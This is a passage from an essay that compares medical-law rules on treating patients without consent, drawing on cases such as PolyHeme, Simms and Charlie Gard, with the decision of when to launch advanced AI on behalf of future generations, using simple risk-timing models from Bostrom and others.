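Critics reply that this gives no guidance when the person has no will to interpret. Someone who has been unconscious since birth has never shown a preference for anything, so any interpretation of her preferences will be a judgment about what is good for her. The reply seems right, and it applies even more plainly to posterity. But the committee's worry also applies to posterity, because a surrogate can easily mistake his own values for posterity's good, and nobody from posterity will be there to correct him. That is a reason to keep to the few interests that almost anyone would have.

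### Survival, health and freedom

None of these proposals is about AI, but they suggest three interests that we can attribute to future people now. Future people will want to survive, to be healthy, and to choose their own course.

Advanced AI serves posterity's interest in survival if it lowers the total risk of catastrophe, which depends on the three probabilities set out earlier. Hale began from a strong presumption that it is in a person's best interests to stay alive, and she asked whether giving the treatment was in the patient's interests, rather than whether withholding it was. By analogy, the burden would be on people who want to develop AI to show that it is good for posterity.

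Posterity's health might improve a great deal, since later generations would presumably inherit any medicine developed with AI for people alive now. But they have less reason to hurry. A woman who is 70 today may die before slower research finds a cure, whereas people born in 2300 will probably have that cure whether AI arrives in ten years or in a hundred. AI could also damage posterity's health, for instance by helping someone design a new disease.

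The effect on freedom is the hardest to judge. Safe AI could free people from work they dislike and allow ways of living that nobody has thought of yet. It could also help a small group stay in power forever. That would count towards AI catastrophe risk if it permanently ruined humanity's prospects, even if nobody died, but milder losses would not. For example, people might live comfortably but no longer know how to run a hospital or a power grid without AI, and they could not easily go back. Feinberg's trustee would want to know whether that is more like losing one's legs or having missed gymnastics. A society that has not developed AI can still do so later, which favours waiting, but extinction would remove all its choices.

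The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* provides another argument for waiting. A surrogate must consider whether the person will have capacity later, in case the decision can wait until then, according to the explanatory notes. Unlike John Storar, most future people will be able to decide, if nobody has already decided for them. But the people of 2100, for example, would also be choosing for the people of 2200.

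Waiting also exposes everyone to the background dangers. If these add about 0.16 percentage points of risk a year, which is Beckstead's figure, and safe AI would remove them completely, a ten-year delay would reduce total risk only if it cut AI catastrophe risk from 5% to below about 3.5%. A thirty-year delay would have to cut it to about 0.2%. A surrogate who found the first reduction plausible but not the second might support a short halt and oppose a long one.

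The surrogate would also have reason to keep the decision under review. Hale approved of the first judge's reluctance to rule out treatments in advance while James's condition was still changing. One could object to a permanent ban on advanced AI for the same reason.

### One patient and many

In Hale's account, the test concerns "this particular patient at this particular time". English judges have held that, logically, a patient can have only one best option. But what is best for one patient may be bad for another. If two people need the only ventilator in a hospital, it may be in the best interests of each to have it, and the test does not determine who should get it.

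Judges have mostly left such choices to others. Hale mentions a case in which the court declined to interfere when a health authority refused to pay for more treatment for a child with leukaemia. She adds that the Court of Protection, which hears cases under the Act, is not concerned with whether the health service's policies on providing treatment are lawful.

A surrogate for posterity has to decide for people whose interests conflict. In the earlier example, developing AI was worse for people in roughly the first thirty years and better for those who came later. If the surrogate adds up everyone's gains and losses, the interests of later people will usually outweigh those of earlier people, because there could be so many more of them. This method could justify a large risk to one generation for a small gain to each person in the next hundred generations.

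Scanlon's trustee would resist this, because each objection must come from an individual, and many small complaints do not add up to a large one. The New Jersey judges' refusal to consider a patient's value to others supports the same conclusion. If that rule applied here, a surrogate for the first generation could not accept the risk merely because that generation's grandchildren would be safer. English trust law goes further and generally requires a benefit to each unborn person individually.

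Parents with more than one child face a small version of the problem. Diekema reports that the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross would let parents give up what is best for one child for the sake of the family, provided that every child's basic needs are met. A surrogate could aim for a similar minimum for each generation but could not guarantee it, because a catastrophe would deprive people of even their basic needs, and no generation can be sure of escaping one, with or without AI. The surrogate would still have to decide how much risk of catastrophe each generation may be made to bear.

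## Emergency treatment without consent

The law lets a surgeon operate without consent on a patient who is bleeding to death, on certain conditions. The surgeon has minutes to decide and often no relative to ask, whereas David James's doctors and family had months to argue about his treatment. Of the conditions, the hardest to apply to AI is that the decision cannot wait.

Lord Goff gave the fullest account of these conditions in the House of Lords' 1989 decision in the case of F. Judges had long accepted that necessity could justify damaging one person's property to protect other people, as when people destroyed houses to stop the Great Fire of London from spreading. Goff was more interested in acts that help the person they would otherwise wrong, such as dragging a man out of the path of a car. He found old precedents in Roman law, which let someone look after the affairs of a householder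 who was away for a long time, and in the common law, which let the master of a ship far from home act for an owner he could not reach.

Goff drew two requirements from the cases on agents of this kind. There must be a need to act when it is not practicable to communicate with the person, and the act must be one that a reasonable person would choose in the best interests of the person being helped. Even then, nobody may step in when someone more suitable is available and willing, or act against the person's known wishes.

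Goff did not require an emergency for treatment without consent. He regarded emergencies as just a common reason why nobody can ask the patient first. A stroke victim who cannot speak may need washing and feeding for years, and it would be odd to call that an emergency. But how long a patient will be unable to consent affects how much a doctor may do. If the patient will soon wake up, the surgeon should do only what is reasonably required before then, and consult the patient about the rest. With someone like F, who would never gain capacity, Goff saw no point in waiting for consent.

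The American rule, which the Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990) quotes from Prosser and Keeton's textbook on torts, depends more on urgency. It requires that the patient is unable to decide and that nobody with legal authority to decide for them is available. It must also reasonably appear that waiting for consent would expose the patient to a risk of death or serious injury that prompt action would avoid. Finally, it must be true that a reasonable person would consent in the circumstances and that the patient probably would too.

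In 1979 an ambulance brought Georgette Malette, unconscious and bleeding heavily, to a hospital in northern Ontario after a crash that killed her husband. A nurse found a signed card in her purse stating that she was a Jehovah's Witness and wanted no blood under any circumstances. Dr Shulman, who was treating her, was not satisfied that the card expressed her current view. He gave her transfusions and refused to stop when her daughter arrived and objected. Malette recovered and sued him. The trial judge found that the treatment might well have saved her life, but awarded her $20,000 for battery, and the appeal court upheld the award.

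### Two unplanned operations

Surgeons sometimes find an unexpected problem during an operation, when the patient cannot discuss it. Two Canadian cases show how much surgeons may do without consent.

*No waiver necessary for a medical emergency* summarises *Marshall v Curry* (1933), in which a surgeon repairing a hernia discovered that the patient's left testicle was badly damaged and removed it. The patient sued because he had not agreed to the removal. The court dismissed the claim because neither man had expected the problem and the surgeon had acted to protect the patient's health and possibly his life.

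Ruchi's *Murray v McMurchy* describes a later case, which the doctor lost. While delivering a baby by Caesarean section in British Columbia, he noticed several fibroid tumours in the mother's uterus. He thought another pregnancy might endanger her, so he tied her Fallopian tubes during the operation. Her husband had signed a general consent form, but it did not mention sterilisation. In 1949 the judge awarded her $3,000. He accepted that the doctor meant well and that the fibroids could cause trouble later, but nothing about them required sterilisation that day.

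Both surgeons spared their patients a second operation. The cases differ in what would have happened if the surgeon had closed the incision and asked for consent a week later. Marshall's damaged testicle was already a threat to his health. Murray would be in danger only if she became pregnant again, and she had plenty of time to decide what to do about that risk.

The background dangers that AI might avert fit neither case neatly. Like Marshall's illness, they already exist, and a pandemic could start this year. But the chance of one that would wipe out humanity in any given year is small, so humanity could probably take a year to deliberate and survive. It could not, however, postpone a pandemic while it deliberated, as Murray could avoid her danger by not becoming pregnant.

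### Experiments on patients nobody can ask

The doctors in these cases used familiar treatments. American regulators have also had to decide when researchers may try an unproven treatment on people who cannot agree to it, because otherwise nobody could test new treatments for cardiac arrest or severe bleeding. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) created what the agency called a "narrow exception" to the usual requirement of consent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, a review board may approve such a study only if it finds all of the following:

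1. The patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and researchers need a study to find out what works.
2. Consent is not feasible. The patients are too ill to give it, treatment has to begin before anyone can reach a legal representative, and researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance.
3. The study could benefit the patients in it directly. Animal and other preclinical studies must support this, and the risks must be reasonable given the patients' condition and what doctors know about the standard and experimental treatments.
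4. Researchers could not practicably do the study without the exception.
5. The researchers have worked out how long they have to start treatment, and will use that time to try to find a representative and, if possible, ask for consent.
6. A proper consent procedure and form are ready for every case in which someone can use them.
7. There are extra protections. The researchers or the board consult representatives of the communities where the study will take place, and the public learns about the plans and risks beforehand and the results afterwards. An independent committee monitors the data. If no representative can be reached, researchers try to give a family member the chance to object.

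Afterwards, someone must tell the patient or the family about the study as soon as feasible and explain that the patient can leave it without penalty. A board that rejects a study must give its reasons to the company paying for it, which must pass them on to the FDA and to other boards considering the same study.

### PolyHeme

The best-known dispute about the exception concerned PolyHeme, a blood substitute made by the Illinois company Northfield Laboratories. People with severe injuries often bleed to death on the way to hospital, partly because ambulances do not usually carry blood. PolyHeme could carry oxygen and was compatible with every blood type.

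*Human Polymerized Hemoglobin for the Treatment of Hemorrhagic Shock* (Moore, Moore and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial of 714 injured patients with very low blood pressure at 29 American trauma centres. Ambulance crews gave each patient either PolyHeme or salt solution, assigned at random. On arrival at hospital, patients who had received salt solution could receive blood. The others continued with PolyHeme, up to six units in the first twelve hours, before doctors used blood.

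Within thirty days, 13.4% of the PolyHeme group had died, compared with 9.6% of the control group. Duke Health, which took part in the trial, reports that the groups had 350 and 364 patients, so about 47 and 35 died. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers, who included Northfield's chief executive, judged the outcomes comparable and concluded that PolyHeme's benefits outweighed its risks when a patient needs blood and none is available.

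The difference in deaths was not statistically significant, but by a rough calculation, the true difference could still be anywhere from about one fewer to eight more deaths per hundred patients given PolyHeme. For PolyHeme to count as no worse, Northfield Laboratories (2007) had set seven percentage points as the limit for the top of such a range. In 2009, Fierce Biotech reported that the FDA had rejected the product because its risks outweighed its benefits and the trial had missed its main target.

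The argument about consent began before the results were known. In March 2006 Senator Charles Grassley (2006) sent the FDA an open letter by three bioethicists, Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson. They supported research under the exception and did not object to the ambulance stage of the trial, where salt solution was the only alternative to PolyHeme and many patients died. But they objected to continuing without consent in the hospital, where blood was available. Blood has risks too, and PolyHeme might have proved better, but they saw that as a reason to test the two on patients who consented. They thought the study's designers had blurred two meanings of "unsatisfactory" by applying it both to salt solution, which cannot correct this kind of shock, and to blood, which is an effective treatment with some drawbacks.

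They also wondered why the hospital phase lasted twelve hours, when most of these patients reached a trauma centre in less than one. The most likely reason was that it imitated the situation of wounded soldiers who could not be evacuated. If so, civilians in American cities were taking an extra risk for the benefit of soldiers overseas without having been asked. Several review boards had spotted the problem, but there was no confirmation that anyone had formally told the FDA.

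Northfield replied, according to Medical Device Daily, that blood might not be the best early treatment for these injuries. It pointed out that the FDA and 32 review boards had approved the study, and that the monitoring committee, after examining data from the first 500 patients, had recommended finishing it. Residents who wanted to opt out had to wear a blue wristband. BioEdge's *Trauma Trials Stir Controversy* reported complaints that few people knew about the trial and that the consultation had been inadequate.

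The ethicists seem to have been right about the hospital phase, and would have been even if PolyHeme had saved lives. The exception itself is harder to fault. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* describes a later trial that used the exception to give thawed plasma to patients in air ambulances, without changing anything else about their care. Mortality was 9.8 percentage points lower than with standard treatment.

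### Putting AI before the review board

These rules show fairly precisely what a cautious institution requires before it lets someone expose others to a risk they did not choose, though nobody wrote them with superintelligence in mind. In one respect, posterity qualifies for the emergency exception more easily than any patient in an ambulance, because future people cannot be asked for consent and cannot have recorded a refusal. If most living people opposed advanced AI, they would be refusing the risk for themselves and not on posterity's behalf, though their refusal might be weak evidence of what posterity would say.

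The requirement that existing treatments be unsatisfactory is harder to apply to AI. Governments can already reduce the background dangers by, say, stockpiling vaccines or keeping fewer nuclear weapons on alert. These measures are plainly imperfect, but the case for an emergency exception depends on whether they are more like salt solution, which leaves the patient to die, or blood, which usually works. If using them vigorously would remove most of the background danger, that case largely disappears. Someone who thinks they have little effect, or that governments will never adopt them, could reasonably compare them to salt solution.

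There is also little that counts as preclinical evidence for AI. Developers can learn a good deal by testing their present systems, but a weaker system may not behave as a much stronger one will. Early results can also be more encouraging than later ones, as they were for PolyHeme.

A board would also want to know who the treatment was meant to benefit. The civilians in the PolyHeme trial may have borne a risk for soldiers, and future people could bear one for us, since we have more reason to hurry than they do. A surrogate for posterity has to leave out our gains, which may make the recommended launch date much later.

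Only people alive today can be consulted about AI risk, and neither they nor posterity can opt out. Monitoring is harder still. The PolyHeme committee could compare deaths in two groups and recommend stopping the trial after 200 or 500 patients. Humanity has no control group, and an AI system that killed everyone would leave no one to stop the trial. Independent monitors could still examine each more capable system before its release, with the power to stop the next one. A duty to share rejections, like the one in emergency research, could also prevent a developer that failed one safety review from seeking a more lenient reviewer without disclosing the failure.

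On this evidence, a board applying the American rule would probably reject the proposal today. It might approve a later one if safety tests improved but ordinary protection against the background dangers did not. In both cases, the board would need to know how long the decision could safely be delayed.

### How long the choice can wait

A simple version of Binder's timing model gives a rough answer by weighing the risk of launching AI now against the risk of waiting. Let h be the annual background risk, and suppose that safe AI would eliminate it. Let a be the AI risk of launching today, and g the annual rate at which research reduces that risk.

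Waiting another year lowers the AI risk by about g × a. The cost is another year of background danger, h, which makes a difference only if AI would have gone well, so its expected cost is h × (1 − a). Waiting therefore pays as long as

g × a > h × (1 − a),

which is the same as

a > h/(g + h).

Suppose the background risk of catastrophe, h, is 0.2% a year, and AI risk falls at a rate, g, of 10% a year. Then waiting lowers the total risk until AI risk has fallen to about 2%, which takes about 16 years if it starts at 10%. In the first year, delay cuts AI risk by about 1 percentage point, while the background danger adds less than 0.2 points to the total. By the sixteenth year, both changes are about 0.2 points. Launching at once would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. Waiting 16 years reduces that to about 5%, including the background danger during the wait.

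The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Background danger AI would remove, per year | Yearly fall in AI risk | AI risk now | Launch when AI risk reaches | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10% | 10% | 2.0% | 16 years |
| 0.2% | 5% | 10% | 3.8% | 19 years |
| 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 9.1% | 5 years |
| 0.2% | 1% | 10% | 16.7% | none |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10% | 1.0% | 23 years |
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 9.1% | 1 year |
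| 0.2% | 10% | 50% | 2.0% | 32 years |

Slower safety research makes the best delay longer, because the risk takes longer to fall. But if research is slow enough, waiting is no longer worthwhile. The 0.1% row also applies when the background danger is 0.2% and AI would remove only half of it, since people would face the other half with or without AI.

Beckstead's result is sensitive to how the benefit of safety research is spread over time, and nobody knows which pattern is right. He spread it evenly over twenty years, which made waiting slightly harmful. If the AI risk instead falls by the same percentage each year, more of the improvement comes early, about 0.17 points in the first year instead of 0.125, and a delay of three or four years is best in the model.

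The model also assumes that AI risk falls steadily while people wait. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) agrees that delay tends to help when AI risk is high compared with the other dangers, and adds that people might become better at solving the problem if they found ways to enhance human intelligence. But it says AI risk could instead rise if a war broke out, or if computer chips piled up during a pause and AI advanced abruptly once the pause ended. A halt might also deprive safety researchers of the advanced systems they need to study. If AI risk stayed at 10% for ten years, the delay would only raise the total risk, to nearly 12%.

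A surrogate who believed the first row of the table could not call today's decision an emergency. Every year of delay carries some danger, but so did leaving Murray fertile, and her doctor still lost his case. The textbook rule covers dangers that prompt action would avoid, and in this example prompt action adds more danger than it removes. After sixteen years that would no longer be true, and a surrogate who kept waiting would be allowing harm that action could prevent.

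However, he would have to know that the moment had come. Under the model, he should act when AI risk reaches 2%, but experts today disagree about that risk by far more than the difference between 2% and 10%. He would therefore be waiting partly for a way to measure the risk.

### When the surrogates cause the hurry

Developers often give a different reason for not waiting, that somebody else will go ahead if they wait. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan points out that under standard investment theory, this much uncertainty about a technology is a reason to delay, yet the United States and China are both speeding up while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan models their behaviour as a game in which each tries to develop the technology first.

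Suppose two companies could each launch AI today at a 10% risk. Each believes that the other, if left alone, will launch in two years at a 12% risk, and that the first system launched will determine the outcome. Launching now therefore looks safer to both. Each company may be right that it faces an emergency, but the two together do not, because the total risk would be about 5% if both waited sixteen years, on the assumptions in the first row of the table.

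One objection is that people should not be able to use an emergency they created to justify acting without consent. A doctor who needlessly sedated a patient could hardly justify treating them without consent by saying the patient was unconscious. If the companies and governments racing to develop AI could agree to stop, posterity's surrogates still have a safer option, even if they dislike it.

The reply is that a danger is still real even if someone is to blame for it. A surgeon who cuts an artery by mistake must still stop the bleeding, and it would be absurd to forbid him because he caused it. Similarly, an AI company that cannot persuade its rivals to slow down, and that may not have started the race, has to decide what to do while they continue.

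Both points seem correct as applied to different parties, but the reply justifies less than a company may hope. The company can cite only the danger from the rival's AI, not the pandemics and wars that were supposed to justify building AI. Its own system must also really be safer than the rival's, and launching it must really prevent the worse launch. Every company in a race has an incentive to believe both. The surgeon with the cut artery, too, may do only what the bleeding requires and cannot use it to justify the rest of the operation he had planned.

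The research rule also requires investigators who expect to treat patients without consent to spend the available time looking for a relative. Similarly, a developer that cites the AI race to justify going ahead should be able to show that it has seriously tried to end the race, such as by offering to stop if others do and accepting inspections to prove that it has stopped. Without such attempts, it is hard to tell whether the company is trapped in the race or racing willingly.

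### What posterity could tell us later

Murray's doctor should have waited because Murray could then have decided for herself. Delaying the launch would not give posterity the same choice. Nobody born during a sixteen-year delay would be 18 when it ended. After a thirty-year delay, the oldest people born during it could vote on the launch, but they would be voting on a risk to themselves and to people not yet born, who still could not consent.

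As a group, then, posterity resembles F more than it resembles a patient under anaesthetic. Goff thought that waiting for consent was pointless in her case, and that her doctors did not have to show that treatment was necessary as long as it was in her best interests. That helps the case for AI a little by removing one reason for delay. The other reason remains, which is that waiting may bring better information and a safer launch. The value of that depends on figures like those in the table.

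Yet each future person, unlike F, will probably be able to make decisions one day, so Goff's advice about the patient who will soon wake up still has some use. The surgeon should do only what cannot wait until the patient wakes up. Similarly, people who launched AI to prevent wars and pandemics could try not to let it determine how their descendants are governed in 2200, since those descendants may have their own views about it.

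## Untested and dangerous treatment for a dying patient

A review board that rejected advanced AI for lack of evidence might decide differently if humanity were certain to die without it. English judges have let doctors try untested and possibly fatal treatments on patients who could not consent and would otherwise die. Nick Bostrom thinks people alive today are in much the same position as those patients, but it is less clear that posterity is.

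### Two teenagers with variant CJD

*Simms v An NHS Trust* (2002), a case in the High Court of England and Wales, concerned Jonathan Simms, 18, and a 16-year-old girl whom the judge called JA. Both had variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), the human form of mad cow disease, in which abnormal proteins build up in the brain and damage it. Patients lived an average of 14 months after their first symptoms, and no known drug could slow the disease. Jonathan had been ill for 15 months and JA for three years.

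Jonathan had been a talented sportsman who planned to go to university. By December 2002 he was confined to bed and could say only an occasional word. But he smiled at his favourite dance music, scowled at music he disliked, and got excited when his football team scored. JA could raise a finger, enjoyed outings, and became anxious when her mother left the room. Neither had the capacity to decide about treatment.

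Their parents wanted to try pentosan polysulphate, a drug already licensed in Germany and the United States for bladder inflammation and blood clots. Drugs of this kind do not pass easily from the blood into the brain, so a Japanese researcher, Dr Doh-ura, had pumped it directly into the brains of animals infected with scrapie, a related disease of sheep. Untreated mice died around day 52. A high dose from day 10 delayed the disease until about day 142, and a medium dose from day 42, when the mice were already ill, kept them alive until about day 72. High doses gave several dogs seizures, and five of them died within a week.

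Nobody had tried the treatment on a human. The neurosurgeon, Mr T, proposed two operations, one to put a tube into the brain and one to fit a pump under the skin of the abdomen. He would start with about 3% of the high animal dose and increase it daily. His main worry was bleeding in the brain, because the drug thins the blood. The tube alone carries about a 0.5% risk of bleeding, and he put the risk with the drug at 5% at most. That 5% covered everything from a few days of headaches to a fatal stroke, so the risk of death was lower.

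The experts were divided. Mr T wanted to go ahead. Dr Knight, a neurologist, thought the chance of benefit was very theoretical, but would offer the drug to a family that understood this. Professor Will, who had set up the national CJD surveillance unit, wrote that the treatment was not in the patients' best interests because it might well cause pain or distress and would probably do no good. However, he had believed that all the mice received the drug before they became ill. Dr Doh-ura, speaking from Tokyo, explained that signs of illness had appeared by about day 35, and added that his colleagues were about to treat patients in Japan.

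Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, the judge, first asked whether a responsible body of medical opinion supported the treatment, which is the usual English test of a doctor's professional conduct. She thought a strict version of this test would have prevented anyone from trying penicillin or heart transplants. Mr T supported the treatment and Dr Knight did so more cautiously, which was enough to show that it would not be irresponsible. She still had to decide whether it was best for these two patients.

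She decided that it was. Both patients still enjoyed something of life, so even a slightly longer life was worth having, and the drug offered some chance of that. Without it they would certainly die soon, so they had "very little to lose". The pain of surgery and the upset of going into hospital would be brief. She gave considerable weight to the views of the parents, who understood the risks and thought their children would have chosen to try it. She also accepted their assurance that they would not prolong their child's life if the treatment went badly wrong.

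Butler-Sloss thought experimental treatment reasonable where the disease was progressive and fatal, there was no alternative, the patient had some chance of benefiting, and there was no significant risk of adding to the patient's suffering.

### What happened to Jonathan

The hospital trust's committee met on the day of the judgment and refused to allow the treatment at its hospital. Two government advisory committees did not recommend the drug either. According to The Independent, one of them had acknowledged that health professionals may be more risk averse than patients or families when a disease is incurable. Jonathan's father had taken this remark as a reason to go to court.

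The Department of Health looked for another hospital, and Jonathan received the drug in 2003. The Independent's *Father's legal fight wins son time, but raises ethical issues* reported eight months later that he had not suffered the bleeding the experts feared, and that his condition seemed stable. By December 2004, according to RTÉ's *CJD patient no longer terminally ill*, he was no longer considered terminally ill. *Cerebroventricular infusion of pentosan polysulphate in human variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease* (2005) describes a young man, apparently Jonathan, who had no side effects from the drug in 18 months but whose scans showed that his brain continued to shrink.

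BMJ's *Man with vCJD dies after a long and public illness* (2011) reported that Jonathan died after living with the disease for ten years. An injunction protected JA's identity, and the news coverage focused on Jonathan.

Ten years is far longer than 14 months, but one case is not enough to show that a drug works. JA had already survived for three years without it, which Butler-Sloss credited to the care she received at home. Doctors who later followed seven British patients on the drug found that they lived longer, on average, than other people with their diseases, though the tubes in their brains often caused complications. There was no control group, so it is hard to separate the drug's effect from the effect of having a family determined enough to obtain it.

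The judge's decision would have been just as reasonable if Jonathan had died of a haemorrhage in the first week.

### KG and Charlie Gard

In 2018 Mr Justice Cohen followed her reasoning in the case of KG, a man with CJD. KG's doctors in London wanted to give him PRN100, an antibody that no patient had received before. According to the law firm Bevan Brittan's *Case summary University College London Hospitals v KG 2018 EWCOP 29*, Cohen thought that the prospect of a longer life was a benefit worth having. He also thought that KG would probably have agreed to the treatment and should not miss it merely because he could not consent. The hospital suggested that it need not come back to court for later patients whose families agreed. Cohen thought this was premature while the outcome remained unknown.

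A year earlier, another High Court judge, Mr Justice Francis, had refused experimental treatment for Charlie Gard. Charlie was eight months old and had a rare inherited disease that deprived his muscles and brain of energy. He could not breathe without a ventilator and had severe brain damage. His parents had raised money to take him to the United States for nucleoside therapy, which seemed to have helped some patients with a milder, related disease. Nobody had tried it on his form of the disease, even in mice.

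The American specialist who offered the therapy did not expect it to repair Charlie's brain. His parents accepted that his life was not worth prolonging without hope of improvement. Francis concluded that the therapy would be futile and that doctors should withdraw the ventilator, since Charlie could probably feel pain. The parents lost their appeals, and Charlie died in July 2017.

Jonathan and Charlie were both certain to die, neither had an alternative treatment, and both had devoted parents who were willing to take the risk. But Jonathan's life was worth having as it was, so a drug that merely slowed the disease could help him. Charlie needed to get better, and hardly anyone thought he would. So even when death was certain, an experimental treatment was justified only if it offered the patient something of value without intolerable suffering.

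Humanity is more like Jonathan in this respect. Its present life is worth preserving, so AI that only kept civilisation going for another few centuries would do it some good. But this also means that humanity has a lot to lose, whereas Jonathan had little to lose only because he was about to die anyway.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

The title of a 2023 article by Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy in the magazine *Nautilus* called building superintelligence riskier than Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison is misplaced, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette goes home safely, whereas people who refuse to build superintelligence still face disease, old age, war and pandemics.

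Bostrom instead compares them to a patient with severe coronary artery disease. Without bypass surgery, she can expect to live for several more months. Her risk of dying on any one day is small, but it accumulates. Surgery might kill her on the operating table, or it might give her many more years in better health. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that everyone else alive now will follow within decades unless something changes. He hopes that superintelligence would find ways to cure diseases and reverse ageing.

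His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average without it, and let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone. If the launch goes well, he assumes that medicine could keep everybody's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

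(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x has to be below about 97%, the limit mentioned earlier.

The threshold depends on how many years people would gain. If success meant an average of 60 more years instead of 1,400, the same calculation would give a threshold of 33%. Bostrom also thinks few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, although the average result is the same as not playing. Accounting for this risk aversion makes the best delay somewhat longer in his models.

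### How long the living should wait

Like the heart patient, people might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. Bostrom's basic timing model resembles the earlier one for posterity, but the cost of waiting is that people continue to die, at a rate of 2.5% a year, or one in 40. The launch date that gives people alive today the most expected years comes when AI risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

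where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the continuous rate at which AI risk falls. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch when it reaches about 19%. The table gives the best delay for several other cases, using his formula.

| AI risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
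|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none | 1.6 years |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

As in the earlier model, very slow progress on safety can make waiting pointless, while a short wait is enough if progress is very fast. Only a high starting risk justifies a long delay.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves steadily. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers build a system with general human-level abilities, because researchers can then test the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. If safety tests are available, the best launch date is earlier when a system keeps passing them and later when it keeps failing.

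He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, drive the work into secret military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. For these reasons he does not present his results as a policy recommendation.

All these results are for people who exist now. Bostrom's models place no value on humanity's survival beyond those people's lifetimes.

### The patient nobody asked

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds this restriction alarming, especially from Bostrom, who helped persuade many people to care about the far future. He also objects that the models mostly count well-being and ignore what people want. He suspects that an average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks developers should have the agreement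 of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

Some online readers similarly complained that the paper treats surgery as something a social planner could order without asking the patient. Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that an analysis of the tradeoffs could help whoever had to decide. He added that he did not think ethics was only about the interests of existing people.

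This is a fair answer. A surgeon has to work out the odds before discussing them with the patient, and doing so is not an assault. But the surgeon still has to ask for the patient's consent. Butler-Sloss relied on parents' evidence about what Jonathan and JA would have wanted because the two could no longer say, whereas most adults alive today can.

Even a modest concern for future generations would lead people to launch AI later. One reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for posterity's sake. If AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, entirely self-interested people would launch after about 9 years, when the risk was 32%. Under the reader's assumption, they would wait about 22 years, until the risk had halved again to 16%.

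Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of doom could also stand for the share of the population that dies. In the simple calculation, a 97% chance that everybody dies is then equivalent to a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years each. Bostrom replied that the calculation covers only life expectancy, that fairness matters too, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance.

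The two outcomes are very different for posterity. If 3% of the world's eight billion people survived, the remaining 240 million or so could have descendants, but if nobody survived, there would be no posterity.

### The same calculation for posterity

A surrogate for posterity has to replace years of life for present people with humanity's chance of surviving. The earlier condition for lowering total risk then becomes

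(1 − a)(1 − c) > 1 − b.

The left side is humanity's chance of surviving with AI, and the right side is its chance without it. Solving for AI catastrophe risk gives

a < (b − c)/(1 − c).

If background risk (b) is 10% and residual risk (c) is 2%, the limit is 0.08/0.98, or about 8%.

| Risk without the treatment (b) | Risk that remains if it succeeds (c) | Highest acceptable risk from the treatment (a) |
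|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 2% | 8% |
| 10% | 8% | 2% |
| 50% | 10% | 44% |
| 95% | 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 50% | 98% |

The last two rows are closer to Jonathan's situation. He was going to die of the disease with or without the drug, so the risks have to be measured over a fixed period. Suppose he had a 5% chance of living another three years without the drug, and a 10% chance with it if the surgery went well. Then surgery with a 50% risk of killing him would leave his overall chance unchanged at 5%. The actual risk from surgery was at most 5%, so the judge did not need to know exactly how well the drug would work.

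In the first three rows, even perfect AI could not justify a risk above 10%. One pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, carries a risk of about 17%. If b were 10%, that risk would be too high for humanity even if survivors faced no further danger. If b were 50% and c were 10%, it would be a good bet. Hunt and Yampolskiy's comparison leaves out the danger of not playing, as Bostrom says, but how much that matters depends on b.

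The formula also gives extinction and a permanently ruined future the same value. Butler-Sloss distinguished death from prolonged suffering, and she had the parents' promise that they would not keep a suffering child alive. Nobody could make that promise for people living under a permanent AI-backed tyranny. A surrogate who followed her would therefore want separate evidence that AI was unlikely to leave posterity alive but miserable, even if a was below the limit.

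### Who is dying

Existing people resemble Jonathan because they are all going to die. Without a radical advance in medicine, each of them has a close to 100% chance of dying within the next 100 years. Someone in that position who wants above all to go on living may reasonably accept a dangerous cure.

Humanity does not age in this way. When a woman dies at 85, her grandchildren live on. The 170,000 deaths a day are a strong reason for people alive today to hurry, but they don't add to b, because humanity survives them.

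The difference is large even if everyone follows the same timing rule. If AI risk is 10% today and falls by 10% a year, self-interested people now alive would launch immediately, because the risk is already below their 19% threshold. Posterity's surrogate, facing a background danger of 0.2% a year, would wait the 16 years calculated earlier.

Bostrom reaches a related result for living people. If they could expect ageing to slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch, because most of them would still be alive when it happened. For this reason, some readers thought he should have given more weight to ordinary medical progress. People who expect to live very long lives even without superintelligence have interests closer to posterity's.

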